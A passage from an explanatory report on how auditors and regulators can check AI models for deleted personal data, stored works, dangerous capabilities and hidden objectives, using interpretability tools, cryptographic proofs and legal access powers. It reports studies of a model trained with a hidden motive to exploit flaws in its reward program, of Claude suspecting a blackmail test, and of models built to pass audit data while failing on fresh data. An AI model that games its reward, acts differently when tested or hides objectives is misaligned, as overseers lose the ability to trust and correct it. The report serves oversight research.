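$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

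so the network has to rebuild *h* accurately while using few features. A person or another AI model then looks at the texts that activate each feature and gives it a label, such as "chocolate in recipes".

The features an autoencoder learns could help identify a hidden objective or dangerous knowledge. They are less promising for a single patient's record or an obscure song, because the autoencoder may never learn a feature for something so rare. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) warns of unpredictable gaps in what the features cover. If no feature for sabotage is active, the model may not be representing sabotage, or the autoencoder may not have learned a feature for it.

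### Tools that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains oracles to handle arbitrary questions, so an auditor can ask directly whether a model is concealing a goal. But the question itself may lead the oracle to make a plausible guess. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the confidence figures oracles state do not help predict whether their answers are right.

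A natural language autoencoder produces a description without a question. It consists of two models trained together. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a text *z*, and the reconstructor *R* tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

In the versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

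Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests its method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation to exploit known errors in the program that had scored its replies during training. This motivation produced dozens of odd habits, including adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI agent had to find their common cause. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the method and in under 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits but not the motivation behind them.

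This result directly concerns hidden objectives, and the gain is large in relative terms, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. Earlier work on the same model had also shown the researchers which layer to read, an advantage an ordinary auditor would lack. Tools trained on a later layer revealed some of the model's habits but not the motivation behind them.

The descriptions can also be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text could still misdescribe what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an early tool whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified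 the same activations better than the tool did.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) found that the standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Auditors can check details about a conversation against its text, but they need to check a claimed motive by other means, such as changing the prompt or searching the training data.

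### Finding nothing inside a model

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) suggests several reasons why a description of an activation might omit useful information. The activation may not contain it, mentioning it may not improve the reconstruction, or the tool may not have learned to report it. An auditor can't tell from the omission which reason applies, and the omission is evidence of compliance only if the activation lacks the information. More training doesn't necessarily help, since scores on some of the paper's tests fell as training continued, even while reconstruction improved.

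Other tools have the same problem. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A linear probe may miss information that a more complex probe would find, as happened in one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiments. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool missed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude had stated this suspicion in its written reasoning. They had sampled only 50 tokens from each response, but the tool found no sign of the suspicion even in tokens next to the statement.

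Auditors who use activation tools still need to find the right input, because activations exist only for the inputs they run. If nobody sends the trigger for a hidden behaviour, the activations may contain no sign of it. A record held in disconnected weights would never affect the activations, whatever the input.

There is no agreed test for when an interpretation of a model is complete. Even if the activations could be perfectly reconstructed from a text description, the text could still misdescribe them, and other inputs would produce different activations. So finding no sign of a goal inside a model doesn't prove that the goal is absent. For example, if a tool detects 15% of hidden motivations and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability of a hidden motivation only from 50% to 46%.

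### A blinded audit of medical models

Weights may add little when outputs are easy to explore. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. The models used 25 facts about each patient to predict either death or a combined outcome of death or dependency. They then made three flawed copies of each model, giving 24 flawed models and eight clean ones. The flawed copies underestimated risk for a group of patients, reversed the effect of a risk factor, or made the predicted risk jump abruptly at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age.

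OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could send the model data for invented patients and see the predictions, but it had no access to the weights and wasn't told that anyone had planted flaws. Liu and Yang set the judging rules in advance, and a program applied them.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 80% to 99%. A script the researchers wrote knowing the three flaw types found the flaw in all 24 models.

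The program could check 1,089 of the problems that the audits reported, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failures described real but small effects, and 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed more problems per run for clean models than for flawed ones (17.3 versus 10.0), so a long list didn't indicate a planted flaw.

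In a secondary test, the auditor had access to the weights of the two clean neural networks. In each audit, it also had to write a formula that reproduced the model's predictions. Its formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the predictions with the weights and 94.7% with queries alone, so the weights made almost no difference to how well it described these networks. Because the test included no flawed networks, it doesn't show whether weights help to find flaws.

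These models are much easier to audit than a chatbot. They take 25 numbers and return one, whereas even a ten-token prompt from a 100,000-token vocabulary has 10⁵⁰ possibilities. They can't refuse a question or behave differently during a test. The flaws were also common, since even the rarest reversal changed predictions for 1% of patients. The instructions also listed the three kinds of problem to report.

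The study also tested a claim about outputs, because Liu and Yang added each flaw to the prediction after the clean model had calculated it. The flaw was never in the model's weights. The study's success supports using AI agents to find faulty behaviour, but it doesn't support using queries to certify what a model contains.

### Better black-box tools or internal evidence?

The results so far favour black-box tools for finding problems. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the best black-box tools in AuditBench beat every white-box tool. Their findings are also usually simpler to check, because anyone can rerun a revealing prompt. An auditor with a limited budget would probably find more violations by improving black-box tools than by training a sparse autoencoder.

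Better prompts can't settle every claim about a model's internals. Even when a hidden property affects a model's replies, an auditor may not know what to test for. Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits never detected a secret loyalty until the auditors learned whom it served. Replies that show no problem therefore can't rule one out. Access to internals may not settle the question either, because the successes of today's interpretability tools have mostly been on planted flaws, and the tools have no established error rate on natural ones.

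This favours black-box tools for current audits and interpretability research for the longer term, but some deeper access is already useful. Comparing activations before and after unlearning showed that some image classifiers retained information they appeared to have deleted. Token probabilities reveal memorised text that repeated sampling would miss, and fine-tuning gives the best available estimate of what prompts might bring out. Auditors don't need a copy of the weights for any of these. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes fine-tuning without content filters as grey-box access, and OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its API when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper.

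## What can be proved cryptographically without revealing the model?

A developer may refuse to share weights and training data because they are trade secrets, and the data may also contain other people's private records. For some claims, the developer can use cryptography instead. It publishes a short value that commits it to a specific model or dataset, then proves statements about that model or dataset without revealing it.

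### Commitments

A developer can publish a short value, called a commitment, that ties it to a particular file without revealing the file. Developers usually make commitments with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same one. A company that publishes the hash of its weights therefore can't later pass off other weights as the same model. If outsiders could guess a file's contents, such as a name and a birth date, the company adds a secret random number before hashing so that nobody can test guesses against the published string.

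A hash tree commits to many records at once. For a dataset of four records *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a hash function *H*, the company computes

$$h_{ab} = H(H(a), H(b)), \qquad h_{cd} = H(H(c), H(d)), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{ab}, h_{cd})$$

and publishes only the root. Suppose the person described in record *c* wants to know whether the dataset includes it. The company sends them *H*(*d*) and *h*_ab. They hash *c*, combine the result with *H*(*d*), combine that with *h*_ab, and compare the answer with the published root. For a dataset of a million records, the company would have to send only 20 hashes.

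Proving that a record is missing is harder, because a few branches don't show what is in the rest of the tree. One solution is to sort the records by identification number. If the numbers are 12, 31, 47 and 80, the company can prove that it has no record 40 by showing that 31 and 47 are neighbours. But the checker has to know that the company sorted the whole tree correctly.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

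A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The company could use one to show that it had sorted the tree. The two sides agree on a program *R* that takes a public statement *x* and private data *w* and returns true or false. The company proves that it knows some *w* for which *R*(*x*, *w*) is true. In an audit, *w* might be the model's weights, and *x* might contain the commitment to those weights, a question and the model's answer.

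A company can always prove a true statement this way. Its chance of getting a false statement accepted is negligible, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

The checker can do much less work than the original computation took. Suppose a company claims that multiplying two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, gives *C*. Recomputing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers *r* and test whether

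$$A(Br) = Cr$$

which takes three million. If *C* is wrong and the arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a prime *p*, the test passes with probability at most 1/*p*, which is tiny for a large prime. This shortcut doesn't hide the matrices, but practical systems combine commitments with related tests that do. As Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, many use a protocol called sumcheck, which reduces a sum over 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds of questions and answers. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds.

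Producing the proof takes the most computation. AI chips are fast at low-precision arithmetic, but the proofs need exact arithmetic modulo a large prime and must account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, one system allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, working one layer at a time. Most systems also convert the model to whole numbers, so their proofs cover a rounded copy of the model rather than the exact calculation its chips performed.

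### What developers can prove, and at what cost

The table gives some of the largest models for which researchers or companies have reported the resources a proof requires. The systems use different hardware and security levels, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Statement | Model size | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The committed model gave this output | 31 billion parameters | 0.019 seconds per token |
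| The developer carried out this fine-tuning step as stated | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
| The developer carried out this full training step as stated | 10 million | About 15 minutes |
| The committed model has this average loss on the auditor's text | 13 billion | About 2 minutes for 512 tokens |

Proofs about outputs have improved the most. The 31-billion-parameter result comes from a commercial system, Attestable. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed about 13 minutes to process 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model, or 0.39 seconds per token. If customers receive and check these proofs, a company cannot pass an audit with one model and serve them another.

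Checks can be faster if the auditor accepts a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the company commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveals a randomly chosen path through them. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a full zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. But checking only a sample can miss a small deviation elsewhere.

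The loss measurement is useful in copyright cases, where token probabilities can reveal memorised text that a chatbot never shows. In the *zkLLMPoT* protocol (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses the text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. A court could learn the probability a model assigns to a song's lyrics without seeing the weights. Liang and colleagues calculate their timings by adding up the times for separate operations on synthetic numbers, and some of the figures in their comparison of model sizes are estimates from curves fitted to measurements. They also warn against reading a certificate as a general guarantee of safety or provenance.

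Training is much harder to prove because it is a long series of steps, each depending on the last. Proving the fine-tuning step in the table took about a thousand times as long as running it. If that ratio held for a 100-day training run, proving every step on the same hardware would take about 270 years. A newer fine-tuning system needs only 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues list no model size for it.

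In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose proving only a random sample of training steps. The developer would commit to the data, the starting weights and the model's design before training, and to intermediate results during it. Devices on the cables between machines would independently record the traffic, so that the developer couldn't invent a consistent history. Afterwards the auditor would pick steps at random, and the developer would rerun them and prove that they matched the commitments and the recorded traffic.

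They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, not counting the cost of the proofs. In June 2026 they thought a working prototype was about three years away. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only part of their network for each token, both of which are important for frontier models.

### Proving that a company unlearned a record

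Since deletion is auditable only as a claim about procedure, it suits this kind of proof better than the other internal requirements do. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a protocol that works as follows:

1. **Agree on the procedures.** The company and its users fix how the model starts, how it trains and how it unlearns. Every record gets a unique identifier.
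2. **Start two lists.** The company commits to the starting model, an empty training list and an empty deletion list.
3. **Train.** The company adds the hashes of new records to the training list, trains the model and publishes new commitments. It proves that it followed the agreed training procedure and that none of the new records is on the deletion list.
4. **Unlearn.** When a user asks for deletion, the company runs the agreed unlearning procedure and moves the record's hash from the training list to the deletion list. It publishes new commitments and proves that it did all this correctly.
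5. **Give the user a receipt.** The company shows the user that the record's hash is on the deletion list. Because the proofs establish that the lists never overlap, the record can't be on the training list.
6. **Keep checking.** Each later update comes with a proof that nothing has left the deletion list and that the lists still don't overlap. The user, or an auditor the user trusts, has to check every one.

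To issue a receipt and later put the same record back, the company would have to break the hash function or the proof system.

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested proofs of training and data removal on very small models. For a linear regression on 100 records, proving the training took about four and a half minutes, and proving that ten records had been removed by retraining took about five. For a neural network with four hidden neurons, the training proof alone took 24 minutes. Proof systems have become much faster since, but chatbots are far larger than these models, with billions of parameters.

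The proof covers whichever unlearning procedure the parties agreed on, even if that procedure doesn't fully remove a record's influence. "Amnesiac" unlearning subtracts the weight changes computed directly from a record, but leaves the record's indirect effect on later changes. Proving this procedure took less than half as long as proving retraining, and the proof was just as valid. A regulator who accepts such proofs therefore has to decide which procedures count as deletion.

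### A missing record and its paraphrase

Suppose a hospital deletes the record "Marta Lindqvist, born 4 May 1961, epilepsy" from its training data, which also includes a letter saying that Ms Lindqvist has had epileptic seizures since childhood. The record and the letter have different hashes, so the hospital can prove that the record is gone even if the retrained model learns her diagnosis from the letter. Even a copy of the record with an extra space would have a different hash.

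The protocol doesn't stop a company from adding an identical record under a new identifier either. Eisenhofer and colleagues don't address this problem, because another person might honestly submit the same or similar data.

Proving a broader statement would catch more. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZKAudit, a system in which a company first proves that a committed model was trained on a committed dataset. Auditors can then ask the company to compute a function of their choice on the hidden data and prove the answer. They could ask how many documents contain both "Lindqvist" and "epileptic", or share ten consecutive words with a song. The search for Lindqvist would find the letter but miss a note about "the patient in bed 12". To cover paraphrases, someone would first have to define exactly which texts count as the same information.

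The hospital might also secretly keep the old model. Proofs attached to each answer could show that customers were using the new model, but a proof about committed files can't show that no other files exist.

### Certifying a failure rate with few checks

Cryptographic commitments and interactive proofs can also reduce the work needed for ordinary output tests. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, published in September 2026, considers an auditor checking the developer's claim about an average, such as the share of replies that are harmful. Suppose the auditor should accept claims correct to within 0.5 percentage points and reject claims wrong by more than 1.5. The gap *g* between these limits is 0.01.

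Without help, the auditor needs on the order of 1/*g*² evaluations, or 10,000. With the protocol, the developer does the 10,000 evaluations and the auditor checks on the order of 1/*g*, or 100. Both numbers ignore constants.

The simplest version is spot-checking. The developer commits to a verdict on each of the 10,000 replies, and the auditor re-evaluates a random sample. To shift the average by one percentage point, a dishonest developer has to falsify at least 100 verdicts, or 1% of them. If so, 100 random checks catch at least one false verdict 63% of the time, and 300 catch one 95% of the time. The paper's main protocol gets similar results with less communication, and the paper proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better.

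If the test inputs have to come from real users, the auditor still needs about 10,000 fresh ones but evaluates only about 100 of the replies. If a public program generates the inputs, the number needed also falls to about 100. The program's random numbers can come from a lottery drawn after the developer has fixed the model, which lets many auditors reuse the developer's work.

The savings shrink when the two sides judge replies differently. If they might disagree on 0.4% of replies, the paper's formula subtracts twice that rate from the gap, leaving 0.002. The developer then needs on the order of 250,000 evaluations and the auditor 2,500.

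Using generated inputs also weakens the conclusion. If the probability of any event can differ by up to five percentage points between generated and real inputs, a certified failure rate of 2% could be as high as 7% in real use. The protocol doesn't measure that difference. Whichever inputs the auditor uses, the certificate covers only a statistic of the model's behaviour, so model A and model B, the invented pair with identical outputs but different stored data, would get identical certificates.

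Relying on human judgment also limits what can be proved. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves, in a standard idealised setting, that no zero-knowledge method can cover every computation that consults an outside source, such as a human judge or a laboratory experiment. But if the source cryptographically signs each answer, every such computation becomes provable. An audit that relies on people to rate harmful replies could therefore have them sign their ratings.

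### Valid proofs, wrong conclusions

A proof about a model's score on one set of test data doesn't show how the model will do on other data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) found that a developer who knows the test data before committing to a model can build one that passes and then behaves very differently. In one experiment, a model was over 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind.

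Such an audit can fail even if every cryptographic step is correct, because it assumes that the model is independent of the test data, and that assumption can be false. Proving that the developer followed the agreed training procedure doesn't solve this, because the developer also chooses the training data, and standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data can miss the manipulation. Of nine published certification schemes examined, six were at least partly vulnerable, although some of the papers gave too little detail for a definite verdict.

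To fix this, the developer should commit first, and the auditor should then test on fresh, independent data. Liang and colleagues' protocol follows this order, but an auditor who picked passages from a public benchmark would lose much of the benefit. Auditors shouldn't reuse test data that a developer has already seen.

### Training logs and trusted hardware

Keeping a training log for others to spot-check takes less computation than proving every training step, but Thudi and colleagues showed how to forge such logs. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed them in the hope that faking one would take at least as much computation as training honestly. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) soon described attacks. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found that the earlier attacks were hard to reproduce or easy to block by changing the checker's settings,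 and then presented attacks that needed less computation and worked across settings. It concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

A newer system, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), records more. It takes a fingerprint of the weights at every update, hashes the data used, and repeats a random sample of updates. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and training took at most 19% longer for the largest. By repeating 1% of updates, the system detected almost all attempts to add, remove or replace enough data to poison a model.

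A single person's record is much harder to detect. If repeated updates were the only safeguard, a 1% sample would catch a single undeclared update only 1% of the time, but at least one of 300 about 95% of the time. The system also relies on a disguised program that signs the log on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate this program, which is an engineering assumption rather than a mathematical guarantee.

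Special hardware can do the signing instead. A chip with a protected area hashes the program loaded into it, runs the program, and signs the hash together with the result, using a secret key the manufacturer installed. Anyone can check the signature. This method is far faster than a zero-knowledge proof and could cover training, unlearning or answering questions, but the checker has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design. Eisenhofer and colleagues also mention limited memory, difficulties with GPUs, and attacks that infer secrets from a chip's side effects.

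Trusting a manufacturer is a particular problem for international agreements, because only a few companies make suitable chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that designing, certifying and installing custom chips for verification would take six to ten years. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead proposes recording network traffic and rerunning random samples on isolated machines. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they become the better choice.

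### Proofs that cover every input

Sampling always leaves some chance of missing a rare failure. A formal proof about a network's performance can avoid this by covering every possible input. For a tiny network, running all the inputs is itself a proof. For example, a network that finds the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has about 17 million possible inputs. A chatbot has far too many possible prompts to run them all.

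A compact proof replaces most of those runs with an explanation of how the network works. The verifier bounds the effect of whatever the explanation leaves out by assuming the worst case for each omitted part. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers (the type of network behind chatbots) trained to find the largest number in a list. They tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. More accurate explanations gave tighter bounds, but small errors with no pattern to exploit added up, which they identify as a key obstacle to applying the method to larger models.

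*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a trade-off between a tight bound and a short proof. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) bounds how closely an interpretability tool reproduces the final activations of a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. This bound therefore concerns the quality of an explanation more than the safety of the model.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied whether a transformer accepts any input at all and whether two transformers always agree. They proved that any method that always answers these questions needs, in the worst case, memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Whether any prompt makes a model recite a song is a question of the same kind. A particular model might still have a short proof, but no general procedure can be relied on to find one efficiently.

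### Which requirements can become provable statements?

To prove that a model meets a requirement, someone must first write the requirement as a program that returns true or false. Parts of all four requirements can be written this way, but these parts cover more of some requirements than of others.

| Requirement | What a developer could prove | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A person's data is gone | The model came from an agreed procedure and a committed dataset without the record | Paraphrases, and models the developer hasn't disclosed |
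| A work is not stored | No training document shares ten consecutive words with it, and the stated prompts produce it with less than a stated probability | Other prompts, and copies that the search misses |
| A capability is absent | The model scored below a limit on fresh tests, including after a stated amount of fine-tuning | Better prompts, tools or training |
| There is no hidden objective | The developer trained the model only on the committed data with the committed code | Any objective the model acquired from them |

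The deletion requirement comes closest to being fully provable, if the law accepts a claim about the training procedure and defines which records it covers. The main obstacle is then the amount of computation needed to prove how a large model was trained.

A court could say that a model stores a copyrighted work if any prompt up to a certain length produces a passage from it with more than a certain probability. This definition is precise, but a developer can only prove that the prompts an auditor chooses don't do this. Nobody has a practical way to prove it for all prompts. Similarly, if a rule on dangerous capabilities fixes the permitted methods and budget, "no method scores above the limit" has an exact meaning, but proofs of individual scores don't establish the maximum.

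A developer cannot directly prove compliance with the ban on hidden objectives, because the ban has no agreed formal definition. The developer could prove that a particular probe gave low readings on an auditor's prompts, because a zero-knowledge proof can cover activations as well as outputs. The auditor would then know that the readings were genuine without seeing the weights, but the proof would not make the probe any better at detecting hidden objectives.

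## What access can regulators demand, and how could rules be made checkable?

Cryptographic proofs require a developer willing to produce them, but a regulator with legal powers can order the developer to give it access to the model. The European Commission gained such powers over general-purpose AI models, including those behind chatbots, on 2 August 2026.

### What EU law allows

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these models, evaluate a model on two grounds. The office may check whether a provider complies with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 isn't enough. It may also investigate systemic risks, in particular after the Act's scientific panel raises an alert.

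The European Commission can request access to a model through an API (an interface for programs) or other technical means, including source code. The request must state its reasons and a deadline. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Source code alone would tell an evaluator little about what a model contains, because what the model has learned is in the weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) therefore matters more for internal requirements. Under its Article 2, access may include:

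- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The provider must not impose any constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can also tell the provider to stop logging the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. With those logs, the provider could read the evaluators' prompts and train the next version to pass the tests.

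The access has to suit the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission can't routinely demand everything. Article 2 doesn't name training data or fine-tuning, although its list is open-ended and some employees will have access to both.

A bigger limit is that Article 92 can be used only for the AI Act's purposes. The Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, but it doesn't forbid a model from containing a song. The right to erasure comes from the GDPR, so a data protection authority would have to use its own powers under Article 58 of the GDPR, which cover access to information, premises and data-processing equipment. A copyright holder would need a court's help to get access. Article 92 is best suited to investigating dangerous capabilities and hidden objectives, since both can create systemic risks.

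### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. No order for access to a model under Article 92 appears to have become public by early December, though the Commission could have made one confidentially. When the Office wants to check compliance, it has to try requesting information under Article 91 before it can order access, so starting with questions doesn't necessarily show reluctance.

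On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In an urgent case, it can also keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, so it doesn't have to prove what is inside the model before acting.

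Staffing may restrict the Commission more than the law does. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, after considering any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

### What US bills would add

Three bills in Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

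| Proposal | Who would examine models | How strict it would be |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Models would have to meet government safety standards before internal or external use |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

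The SAFE AI Act is at the earliest legislative stage of the three. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, as saying the act would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

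An evaluator who works inside a company may not have access to its models. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in worked at OpenAI's offices but couldn't query the main model involved. A law that places evaluators in companies would need a list of what they can do there, similar to the one in the EU regulation. Hungary has also proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026).

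The US government may already be deciding which models companies can release. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, says the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers can't know what requirements their models have to meet, and no outsider can check whether the models met them.

### Four levels of assurance

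Legal access is useful only if someone specifies how much confidence it should produce. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and others, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Higher levels require more access and rely less on the company's unverified claims.

| Level | Access and duration | Example of a conclusion | What could escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | API access to several versions, with filters on or off; a few weeks to a few months | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
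| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews; months | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, plus training data and continuous monitoring; years | The company has done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion |
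| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections; continuous | The company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in cryptography |

The proposal roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

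AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026. An auditor at these levels has to know about every large training run, including any the company wants to hide. The auditor therefore needs a reliable account of how the company uses its computing power, which is technically hard to produce, and records the company can't secretly alter. Attempts to create unforgeable training logs have a poor track record. The proposal's guess was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

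In the AAL-1 example conclusion, the auditor reports the result of a search, and the examples at the higher levels concern what the company did. None of the four describes what a model's weights contain. Ruling out deception by the company removes one important source of error, but an honest company with perfect records may not know whether its model has a hidden objective.

### Secrecy and theft

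Developers have good reasons to be cautious about sharing their models. Someone who copies the weights gets the result of an enormous investment and can run the model without its filters. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
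- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing of its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen login credentials;
- access that continues after the evaluation ends.

The report, from the defence think tank RUSI, draws on 39 experts and had Google's support. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers rather than regulators, but a regulator's staff could also lose a password.

Several arrangements would reduce these risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices. It also suggests using a "clean team", a practice from company mergers in which a few people see the confidential material and stay out of decisions where it would give them a conflict of interest. Another option is to divide the audit so that nobody sees everything. The EU regulation requires the Commission to assess an expert's information security before appointing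 them.

A secure computing environment can prevent the auditor from removing the weights and the developer from watching the tests. Anthropic and AISI have tried one built on protected areas of Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Logs that would help a developer notice a stolen password would also show it the Commission's prompts. One compromise would be to encrypt the logs so that they could be opened only after the evaluation, or earlier, with the Commission's consent, if the developer suspected a break-in.

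Developers can let auditors see token probabilities and fine-tune the model on the developers' own machines, then withdraw that access after the audit. Security concerns therefore don't justify limiting auditors to plain outputs.

Vague promises of access are harder to enforce than specific ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues point out that people disagree about what counts as sufficient. Even standard labels are used differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes token probabilities in black-box access at AAL-1, while many others would call that grey-box access. A rule should therefore list the operations an auditor may perform, such as reading token probabilities or fine-tuning a copy for 10,000 steps. It should also specify the consequences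 of refusing access. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company denies access without adequate justification.

### Three ways to write the same rule

A legislator who wants to keep knowledge of biological weapons out of AI models could require an outcome, a procedure or an internal state.

| The rule requires | Example | How an auditor would check it |
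|---|---|---|
| An outcome | The public service gives usable instructions in fewer than one in 10,000 replies to prompts from an agreed source | Black-box tests |
| A procedure | The developer removes documents on listed topics before training, using an agreed filter | Training data, code and logs |
| An internal state | With filters off and after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the model scores at most five percentage points above a comparison model that never saw the documents | Fine-tuning access and a secret test |

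The outcome rule is the easiest to check, since about 30,000 independent prompts without a failure would be enough to show compliance at 95% confidence. But a developer can comply by adding a filter while leaving the knowledge in the weights.

The procedural rule gives the developer a clear task, and cryptography may one day let outsiders confirm, without seeing the data, that the developer carried it out. But a developer complies by following the procedure whether or not it works. If the agreed filter misses documents in Korean, a model trained on them still passes. The rule could also prevent a developer from using a better method developed after legislators wrote the rule.

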